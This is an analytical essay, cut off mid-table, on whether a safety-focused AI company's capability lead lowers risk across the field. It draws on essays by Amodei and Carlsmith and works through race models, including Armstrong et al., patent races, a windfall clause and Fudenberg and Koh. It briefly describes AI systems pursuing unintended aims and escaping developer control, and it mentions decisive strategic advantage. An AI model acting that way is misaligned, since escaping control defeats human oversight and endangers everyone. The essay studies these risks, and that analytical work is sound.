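# Does a safety-focused AI developer's capability lead make the whole field safer?

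## The argument, its conditions and a worked example

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of their leaders and employees believe that such systems could cause a catastrophe. Someone could use one to make a biological weapon or bring down computer networks, or a system could pursue aims its developers never intended and escape their control. Research on getting AI systems to act as their developers intend is called alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as safety-focused developers, meaning companies that say reducing catastrophic risk is a main purpose, whether or not they act accordingly.

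A company that warns about AI while building it usually argues that others will build it anyway, so it is better for the most careful company to be ahead. In this view, the leading company has time to work on safety before anyone else reaches the same point, its competitors copy what it does, and lawmakers listen to it. Critics reply that leads disappear within months, and that a company that pulls ahead makes its competitors hurry.

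People on both sides tend to conflate two claims: that a careful company with more time makes its own systems safer, and that it makes the whole field safer, counting every developer's systems. The first is plausible, but the second is a much stronger claim, and it is the one that would justify the strategy. A company can make its own models much safer while the total risk goes up.

### From OpenAI's Charter to Amodei's essays of 2026

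OpenAI made an early case for leading in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most human work), because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. So the other half of its strategy was a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project that came close to AGI first, for instance one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

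Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI later dropped the word "safely" from the statement when it restructured into a for-profit business. A mission statement is weak evidence about conduct, but the change matters to the argument because a company that builds a lead for the sake of safety keeps that lead if its purpose later shifts.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, started from a similar worry. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that it was not confident this would go well. *The Checklist*, a planning essay from inside Anthropic, says the practical reason for building advanced models is that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier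 technology. The frontier is the capability of the most capable systems at a given time, released or not. A developer loses that access if it cannot get enough computing power or bungles a major training run.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), two philosophers who oppose racing, fairly set out the research argument behind this in *Against racing to AGI*. They give two reasons why alignment research might depend on frontier systems. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weak ones may not carry over to strong ones, and capable systems can also do some of the research themselves. Both are reasons to be near the frontier, but neither requires being ahead of everyone else. Some people at Anthropic apparently recognized this distinction. A commenter on the forum thread about *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that the company wanted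 to stay near the front so that its research remained relevant, but not at the very front, so as not to speed up the race. This is hearsay, and the commenter already doubted that the company was keeping to it.

The fullest source for the case for actually leading is a series of essays that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the strategy a "Race to the Top". He argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them, that good practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match the practices, and that detailed public analyses of risk improve society's oversight of the industry. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those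 companies become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei says Anthropic's existence is supposed to lower the overall risk from everyone's models, not only its own, compared with a world without the company. He says a leading company can pull others upward "with more force", but acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field. He says the strategy also works from behind, though less powerfully, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

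OpenAI made a comparable claim about its own influence in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*. It credited its progress with stimulating both innovation on safety and vibrant competition, including open-source models and commercial rivals to ChatGPT.

A leading developer can also influence the field through law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He says it later proposed mandatory testing by outside parties, with government power to block a dangerous release. A company at the frontier can also use its own models as evidence of risk. Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software, as the evidence that made AI's risks undeniable to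 policymakers.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. People always ask those who propose slowing down what they would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks there was no good answer in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, and studying them for such dangers was like studying human psychology on bacteria. By 2026 the models had become worth studying. He therefore calls for pacing, which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up with.

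The strongest version of the argument assumes that several developers can build dangerous systems, and that the rest would continue even if one careful developer abstained. If the careful developer leads, it encounters each new danger first, with the best tools for studying it and some months before anyone else does. It uses those months to study the danger, publishes what it learns, shows that caution and commercial success are compatible, and brings lawmakers evidence that they can't get from a think tank. Each of these benefits could fail separately. For example, a lead might give a developer great influence in a legislature but no usable time to study new dangers.

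### What a lead is, and what it means to spend one

A lead is how far one developer's best system is ahead of its rivals' best, usually measured in the months its rivals need to match it. A month's lead represents more capability when progress is faster. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double the speed, a three-month lead covers as much capability as a six-month lead did before, and safety researchers have half the time to deal with the same gain.

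A lead can be private, meaning that it comes from systems the developer has built but not released, which rivals can neither use nor measure. Followers, the developers whose best systems are behind the leader's, then have less to copy and perhaps less reason to hurry, but they also have less to learn from.

The clearest account of how a lead could serve safety is in Joe Carlsmith's essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, but the series gives his own views. He treats AI capability as a line. The capability frontier is the point developers have reached on it, and the safety range is the part they know how to handle safely. The danger begins when the frontier moves out of the range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation shows developers how close they are to its edge, and capability restraint means holding the frontier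 back until the range has caught up.

The safety margin is the distance from the frontier to the edge of the range, or how far the capability that developers can handle safely exceeds the capability they have. It is negative when they have more capability than they can handle safely. The safety-to-capability ratio instead compares a developer's safety effort or knowledge with the capability of its systems, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer has systems at level 20 and can safely handle level 10, so its margin is −10 and its ratio is 0.5. Later it has systems at level 40 and can safely handle level 24. Its ratio has risen to 0.6, and it can truthfully report that safety has grown faster than capability, but its margin has fallen to −16.

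Spending a lead means using some or all of the time ahead for safety work by delaying training, internal use or release. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". Suppose that every developer gains one point of capability a month, and that the leader is at 106 and the followers are at 100. The leader can safely handle only 103, so its margin is −3, and its safety work raises that safe level by half a point a month. If the leader stops capability work for six months, its safe level rises to 106 and its margin to zero. The followers also reach 106, so the lead is gone, but the leader is in a better position than if it had continued capability work. The followers can safely handle only what their own safety work allows, unless some of what the leader produced in those six months has reached them.

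In a real example from November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, according to the Associated Press. He said six weeks was substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Carlsmith contrasts burning a lead with "dropping out of the race", where a developer slows down even though it will fall behind, and with collective restraint, where several developers slow down together by agreement or under regulation. A developer can burn its lead without anyone else's agreement, but, in Carlsmith's words, "you only have as much time as your lead has bought you".

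In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei applied the same idea to countries. He proposed that democracies deny authoritarian countries the chips and chip-making equipment needed for powerful AI, and use the resulting buffer of a few years to build it more carefully. He proposed handling the race between companies within democracies through industry standards and a common legal framework. He expects the extra years to come from a lead held by a group of countries, and does not claim that Anthropic could give the world an extra year on its own.

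### Two objections and four conditions

The simpler objection is that leads erode too quickly to be of much use. Followers imitate the leader, hire away its staff and train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. How long leads have lasted is an empirical question, but Carlsmith points out a structural problem that we can see even without measurements. If all the developers race to get a lead that they can use up later, none of them may end up with much of one.

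Catch-up racing is a more serious objection than erosion because it could make a lead harmful, not just useless. It means that followers speed up their capability work in response to a rival's lead, possibly at the expense of safety work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied to Amodei in December 2026 that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces others to run both races. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff, partly because he considers Anthropic's idea of the top badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that the race to the top works from second place. If most of the influence is available from there, only the remaining influence can justify the extra acceleration of being first.

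Whether followers would race depends largely on what kind of game they are in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma between two rivals. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each rival therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

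Carlsmith doubts that AI has to be like this. In his example with two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50% if you build superintelligence first, 60% if your competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your competitor rushes, you have reason to rush too. If it holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which a more favourable world order if humanity survives may not justify. It can therefore be stable for both to go slowly or for both to rush, and each side's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do. However, the example also counts against the argument for a careful leader. Rushing is attractive because you believe you are safer than your competitor (50% against 60%), and both competitors could believe this about themselves.

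Suppose that followers do not race. The argument from time still depends on four conditions, all of which have to hold together.

The lead has to be real, and the developer has to know it has one. A developer can test its rivals' released models but not the ones they keep in-house, so it may believe it is several months ahead when a competitor privately has an equal system. If the developer then slows down, it unintentionally falls behind. Outsiders know even less. The forum commenter of 2023 could not tell whether Anthropic's Claude, at its release, had been ahead of every existing model or only those the public had seen.

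The lead also has to be long enough for useful work. Amodei thinks a "year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, but by his own account American developers are only a few months apart. A few months may be enough to secure a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) or to repair a known fault, but it would be optimistic to expect a new science of alignment in that time. This is presumably why he relies on coordination in his September essay. If all the leading developers slow down together, the available time no longer depends on the gap between them.

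The developer must then use its lead for safety, although the lead is worth a lot of money and the same months could go into widening it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and his main example is the company's long delay in releasing Mythos. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Outsiders also have trouble verifying a delay. The blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objected to the six-week delay on the grounds that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or would see the new one. The objection doesn't show that the delay was a sham, and the blogger believes that Anthropic did move something, but a rival deciding whether to slow down in return has the same difficulty checking.

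Finally, the result has to reach other developers or reduce the harm their systems can do. The part of one developer's work that others can use is called spillover, and safety work spills over when a company publishes a method that its competitors are able and willing to adopt. Alternatively, the leader's systems can protect the world against other developers' systems, for example by finding and repairing the software flaws that a careless developer's model would exploit. If neither happens, even a lead used well leaves one safe company in a dangerous field. Amodei concedes this in his January essay, writing that the worst companies can still be a danger to everyone even if the best have excellent practices.

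Influence on norms and laws depends on somewhat different conditions. A company can set an example or testify before a legislature without holding back any models. It does need other people to respond in the right direction, and on that point the objection about racing applies to all three supposed benefits.

### Three developers, with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how much the field's risk depends on the followers. Its numbers are invented and should not be read as estimates. One leader and two followers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole period in which they develop advanced AI. The chances are independent, and any one catastrophe is enough to ruin things for everybody. The field avoids catastrophe only if all three developers do, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the field's risk is 27.1%.

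The leader now uses its lead for safety work and halves its own risk to 5%. If the followers carry on as before, the field's risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 23%, which is less than a sixth lower than before. Even if the leader had no risk, the field's risk would still be 19%.

What the followers do next can add to this gain or wipe it out.

| Case | Leader's risk | Each follower's risk | Field's risk |
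|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 10% | 27.1% |
| Leader improves, followers unchanged | 5% | 10% | about 23% |
| Followers adopt the leader's methods | 5% | 8% | about 19.6% |
| Followers race to catch up | 5% | 13% | about 28.1% |
| Break-even with the starting point | 5% | about 12.4% | 27.1% |

Cutting each follower's risk by two points helps the field nearly as much as the leader halving its own risk. Raising each follower's risk by three points leaves the field less safe than at the start, even though the leader has halved its risk. The break-even value is the followers' risk q that solves 0.95 × (1 − q)² = 0.729. Followers may also both adopt the methods, which takes off two points, and hurry, which adds three. They then end at 11% and the field at about 24.8%, so the lead still makes the field safer, but by less than if the followers' risk had not changed.

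With more followers, a smaller increase in each one's risk cancels the leader's improvement. If ten developers each carry a 10% risk, the field's risk is about 65%, and it falls to about 63% when the leader halves its own. That gain disappears if each of the nine followers' risk rises from 10% to a little over 10.5%.

Treating developers' failures as independent is a simplification that affects the result. Developers use similar methods and may share blind spots. In the extreme case, a safer developer fails only when the riskier ones fail too. The field's risk then equals that of its riskiest member, so a safer leader can change it only through its effect on the followers. The risk starts at 10% and stays there if the leader improves alone. It falls to 8% if the followers adopt the leader's methods and rises to 13% if they race.

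The result also depends on the starting point. The table compares a field in which the careful developer improves with one in which it doesn't, but Amodei's claim is about a world without Anthropic. Without the leader, the example has two developers at 10% each, with a joint risk of 19%, which is lower than the 19.6% of the cooperative case. The leader's presence would make the field safer only if the followers each reduced their risk to below about 7.7%. A defender can answer that another company would have taken the leader's place with the same 10% risk as the rest, which restores the starting point of 27.1%. Amodei holds a similar view. He wrote in January that if one company does not build the technology, others will do so nearly as fast. The defence of the strategy depends heavily on that premise, which is less obviously true for a leading company than for one in the middle of the field.

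So far, each developer's systems have added their own risk. Suppose instead that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced system, and keeps control of it, can prevent harm from all later ones, either by defending against them or by stopping others from building them. Writers on the subject call an advantage large enough to dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. If the leader is certain to be first, only its risk matters. Halving that risk cuts the field's risk from 10% to 5%, however reckless the followers are. The argument is strongest by far under this assumption, which gives a company that believes it a strong reason to be ahead.

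The assumption that the first system decides the outcome has two weaknesses. One is that the leader has to stay first while it uses up its lead. If it uses all of it, any of the three developers could be first. If each is equally likely to be, the field's risk is the average of the three individual risks, and the break-even point for the followers is 12.5%, almost the same as when every system counts. The other weakness is that developers who believe the first system decides the outcome will expect to lose everything if they come second, so the assumption that makes a lead most valuable also gives followers the strongest motive to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments that believed this would have an incentive to start a war to prevent a rival from getting there first.

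They also question whether the assumption is true. They doubt that winning the race would allow complete domination of the losers, and they argue that the risks are not "one-shot". Some could arise long after the first AGI, for instance if people misuse a well-behaved system, or if societies hand over so much to AI that they gradually lose control of their own affairs. A safe first system does not by itself remove these risks. Amodei seems to agree with them, since he describes a world where a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI and rejects the idea of winning by being first. In such a world, the field's risk depends mostly on the followers, so a leader can greatly reduce it only by changing what the followers do.

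## Race models in which a lead lets the leader be safer

The example with three developers assumed how followers would react to a leader. Race models try to derive that reaction from what each developer wants. The model that best fits the case for a careful leader is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, if rivals can see how far ahead the leader is, the leader takes more precautions the larger its lead, and takes all of them if the lead is big enough.

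### The Armstrong model

Several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, using the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

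A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as there is no disaster, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the gap between the best team and the second-best. We can find the equilibrium (the choices that no team would want to change on its own) by working out when the second-best team would rather lose.

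1. If the leader wins with safety s, the follower gets (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e.
2. To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. Its safety must be below s − Δ. Since its safety is also its chance of success, winning is worth at most s − Δ.
3. The follower therefore prefers to lose as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
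4. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e. If the gap is at least as large as e, it chooses complete safety.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the follower's equilibrium safety level as (1 − e)Δ/e when the capability gap, Δ, is smaller than e. The two teams' scores are then equal, and the more capable team wins the tie. The leader would lose to the follower if it took any more precautions, and taking fewer would add risk without helping it win.

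If enmity is 0.8, a leader with a gap of 0.1 has a safety level of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. With a gap of 0.6, the leader's safety rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. A gap of 0.8 or more would bring the risk to zero.

The small gap is so dangerous because the leader can't maintain a higher level of safety. If it tried 0.5, the follower would get 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 by losing, but it could win with a safety level just under 0.4, so it would cut its precautions to that level. The leader would then cut its own precautions slightly to get back in front, and the follower would do the same. This would continue until the leader reached 0.125, where the follower gets 0.025 whether it wins or loses.

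A developer that goes from no precautions to complete safety gives up one point of capability, so the capability gap can be converted into months. If complete safety would take a developer six extra months, a three-month lead is a gap of 0.5, and at the same enmity the leader can adopt a safety level of about 0.63. If complete safety would take two extra years, the same lead is a gap of 0.125 and allows a safety level of only 0.16. Whether a lead of a few months is large therefore depends on how much careful development slows a company down, and nobody has a good estimate of that for advanced AI.

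The derivation also implies that a careful company with a small lead cuts as many corners as a careless one with the same lead, which is an odd result for anyone who thinks it matters which company is ahead. The e in step 3 is the follower's enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but if two teams had different enmities, the same steps would leave only the follower's in the leader's formula. Even a leader that didn't care who won would prefer to win, because it can win with more precautions than the follower could. The careful company's character helps only if it makes rivals more willing to accept its victory.

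### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means capability matters more than cutting corners. They compare races in which no team knows any team's capability (even its own), each team knows only its own, and every team knows all of them. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

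| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it. When capabilities are public, this is because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

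Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) uses a different model and reaches a similar result about the number of firms. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In some circumstances, consolidation improves matters.

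These results weaken the case for a company joining the race to make it safer. In the Armstrong model with public capabilities, and with μ and enmity both at 1, adding a third team raises the average risk from 67% to 75%. The newcomer can still lower the risk if it is far ahead of everyone else, or if it takes the place of a team that would have entered anyway.

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add risk. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other conditions. The danger comes from a close second team when capabilities are public, and from a weak winner when each team knows only its own. A weak winner requires every team to be weak, and as capability becomes more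 important, accidents of this kind become rare much faster than those caused by a close second team. Public knowledge of capabilities then becomes the more dangerous condition.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this conclusion depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. They add luck to a race between two states. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a better score improves the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 62% of the time at m = 5 and 99% of the time at m = 50. As m approaches infinity, their model becomes the Armstrong model. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners to improve a score gains a state little if luck decides the race. When m is low, public information becomes safer than private information. In the case they simulate, with an enmity of 0.9, this happens below about m = 6.

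In this model, the effect of openness depends on the gap between rivals. They compete less if they learn that it is large and cut corners if they learn that it is small. A leader that wanted to keep the race calm would therefore advertise a large lead and hide a small one. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. The launch of Sputnik, on the other hand, publicly revealed a small gap, and the Americans sped up and launched a satellite four months later. These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test the model.

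### When a follower gives up

A follower in the Armstrong model can cut its precautions, but it can't spend more or drop out. Economists studied both of those choices decades earlier in models of patent races, where firms pay for research until one of them gets the patent and the others get nothing. These models include no danger to the public, so their results are about speed and not directly about safety.

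An invented example shows why the gap matters. Two firms are competing for a patent worth 10. In each round, a firm can spend 2 for a 50% chance of completing one step of the research. If both finish in the same round, they toss a coin for the patent. Suppose each firm has one step left. If both keep spending, each wins half the time, and the race lasts 4/3 rounds on average. Each therefore expects a profit of 5 − 2 × 4/3, or about 2.3, so both race.

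Now suppose the follower needs two steps and the leader needs one. The follower catches up only if it succeeds in a round in which the leader fails. This happens a quarter of the time, and catching up is worth 2.3, so the follower would pay 2 for a chance worth about 0.6. (In another quarter of cases neither firm advances, and the follower faces the same bad bet again.) The follower does better to give up, and the leader can then finish at its own pace.

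*Preemption, leapfrogging and competition in patent races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can make a rival drop out if the rival has no way to jump ahead of the leader. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that, in a race without luck, a firm with enough of an advantage can proceed as if it had no competitor, because the other firm gives up. Harris and Vickers added chance in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In that model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap between them narrows.

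A small lead can therefore provoke racing, while a large one discourages it. In the Armstrong model, a leader with a small lead can also take only a few precautions without being overtaken. If American AI developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, their leads may well be small enough to cause both problems.

The result fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader, because the follower then has a reason to stay in the race. If a new method in the example gave the follower a 50% chance of finishing in a single round, being behind would no longer matter, and both firms would race as if they were level. Imitation has a similar effect. If copying the leader's work cut the follower's cost of attempting the missing step from 2 to 0.5, the attempt would be slightly better than giving up. AI developers can do something like this through distillation. An unexpected change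 of technique could also make a leader's accumulated advantage less useful.

A larger prize also makes a follower harder to discourage. If the patent were worth 40, the follower one step behind would stay in the race even at the full cost. AI companies and their investors expect a very large prize, so discouraging them would probably take a much bigger lead than in an ordinary patent race.

### When a follower gambles

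A follower may also respond to a large gap by taking a reckless risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Both learn about a technology over time, and in each period each state can deploy what it has or wait to learn more. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but at any given level of knowledge it is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

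A simplified calculation shows when the follower gambles by deploying now. Suppose it is sure to lose the race if it waits, and it counts losing as a harm of e and a disaster as a harm of 1. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing without a disaster. The expected harm from deploying is 0.1 + 0.5e, which is less than e whenever e is above 0.2. A less capable follower, with the same chance of disaster but only a 5% chance of winning, gambles only if e is above about 0.67.

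If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower has little chance of success, the follower waits, and a clear gap is safer than a close race. If they are very hostile and the follower is capable enough, a gap can be more dangerous than a tie, because the follower deploys a system it doesn't understand well. Catching up would make the follower more cautious, since it could then get the same performance at less risk.

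A reckless follower could also undermine a careful leader's restraint. In the same model, a leader facing such a follower sometimes deploys a riskier version itself, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. A company might reason the same way about a careless competitor. But the model describes states competing for a decisive advantage, and its most dangerous results require high enmity between them. A company that comes second in an ordinary market can still sell its product, so it has less reason to gamble, unless it believes whoever builds advanced AI first will take everything.

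*Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows that better safety methods can increase the total risk if they encourage competitors to deploy technology they had considered too dangerous. In one numerical example with an enmity of 0.3, competitors hold back their most powerful versions when deploying one carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, and always deploy them when the risk is below about 17%. A method that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would lead competitors to deploy these versions, making the race more dangerous overall. Further improvements would lower the total risk again. A leader's safety research could therefore do harm even if it spreads to followers. It is more likely to help at high enmity, where competitors may already be using their most dangerous systems.

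Besides using its lead to take more precautions, a leader can offer a follower knowledge in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In their model, such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being first are high, whether it holds depends on the size of the gap between the two.

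### Making second place less costly

In the formula s = Δ/e, a leader is safer if it gets further ahead or if its rivals have less to lose by coming second. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study the second option in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because the winner is less dominant and the loser may value some of what the donations pay for.

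Under the clause, the winner gives away a share τ of its profits. Donation enmity, d, is how bad a company considers it for the profits to go to those causes, on the same scale on which a disaster is 1. Bova and colleagues show that the clause multiplies the enmity in the Armstrong formula by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

In the small-gap example, Δ = 0.1 and e = 0.8. If d = 0.2, a promise to give away half of the profits lowers the effective enmity to about 0.44 and raises the leader's safety from 0.125 to 0.225. A promise to give away about 90% lowers the effective enmity to 0.1, which equals the gap, so the leader can be completely safe. Without the clause, it would need a lead eight times as large. The 90% promise also raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.125 to about 0.82, because a smaller prize that it will almost certainly get is worth more than a full prize that it would probably lose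 to a disaster.

A leader gains less from cooperating as its lead grows. At a gap of 0.6, it can achieve complete safety by promising about 29% of its profits, which raises its payoff from 0.75 to 0.94. A leader that is already completely safe gains nothing and generally loses a little. This weakening incentive is a problem for anyone who hopes that a careful company will first get far ahead and then negotiate.

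The calculation assumes that every competitor signs and trusts the winner to pay. The second assumption is hard to accept for a technology as powerful as the one in the model. Bova and colleagues note the concern that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They find that companies rarely have a reason to abandon the clause once they learn their positions in the race, but this finding applies to companies that are still competing and doesn't show that a winner would keep its promise.

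### When the race continues after someone wins

In the Armstrong model, only the winner's risk counts, so a follower that takes almost no precautions is harmless as long as it loses. In the three-developer example, the case for leading was strongest under a similar assumption, that the first system decides the outcome.

The assumption makes a big difference even when the lead is large. With a gap of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader has a safety level of 0.75 and the follower 0.15. If the follower also finishes its system without taking further precautions, and the two systems fail independently, the chance that neither system causes a disaster is 0.75 × 0.15, or about 11%. The risk of disaster is then 89%, up from 25% in the model, even though the leader's safety level hasn't changed.

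Emery-Xu and colleagues work out how teams' choices would change if they expected both systems to matter. They treat overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels, with up to half of the weight on the loser. Risk rises as the loser's weight grows, whether capabilities are unknown, private or public, though the result for public capabilities relies on simulations. Each team's precautions still slow it down as much as before, but it can no longer get their full benefit by winning.

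The assumption that there is only one race also favours the leader. When the gap is smaller than e, the two scores in the Armstrong equilibrium are equal, so the leader has used its entire lead to be more careful than the follower. It loses nothing by this because the race is over. But AI developers release one model after another. If the two teams start the next race with no gap between them, the formula gives a safety level of zero and disaster is certain. A real leader would probably keep some of its advantage in staff, computing power or revenue, but it would still have to rebuild its lead between models or use less of it each time.

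A longer race can also reduce the pressure to cut corners. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers earn something in every round and a large prize at the end, and those who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback. If the final prize is near, reckless developers tend to win out unless a setback is very likely. When cutting corners makes developers 1.5 times as fast and the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%, recklessness spreads even though everyone would be better off being careful. If the final prize is far away and the gains along the way matter more, careful developers do better as long as recklessness is risky enough or others are likely enough to detect it. So if AI turns out to be a long series of profitable products, developers have less reason to cut corners, but being first is also worth less.

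Followers may even prefer to be second. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that an advantage from moving first can cause firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. Such delay supports the argument from spillover, since a leader that deploys first shows others what goes wrong. Deploying too early becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike, which imitation tends to cause.

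Finally, the teams in the Armstrong model receive their capabilities by chance, so the model leaves out the risk that a company creates by building its lead. We can use it to show that a large lead is safer than a small one once somebody has it, but not to work out whether a careful company should try to get one. Answering that question requires a model in which developers choose their speed, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh (2026) and in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

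## Race models in which the leader slows and rivals respond

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an agreement to slow down together is very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what makes coordination so hard. In their first model, a firm that stops can never start again. Their second model, from September 2026, lets firms change speed whenever they like, which is closer to the situation of a leader that wants to give up some of its lead.

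### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, the firms face a shared hazard, which may grow with the distance, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because systems above the threshold stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

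In this model, only the more capable firm's position affects the hazard. A follower adds no danger until it catches up, so a leader that stays on the threshold keeps the whole field safe while it is ahead. This assumption is more favourable to a careful leader than the one in the three-developer example, where every developer's systems added risk.

A firm's profits grow by a proportion α for each unit of capability it gains and shrink by a proportion β for each unit its rival gains. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a follower races until it catches up, and the leader chooses its most profitable response. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other on the threshold move along it at speed g. If they are level but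 slightly above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much profit waiting for safety to catch up.

Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard λ, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard.

| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and level firms on the threshold can't sustain pacing |
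| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
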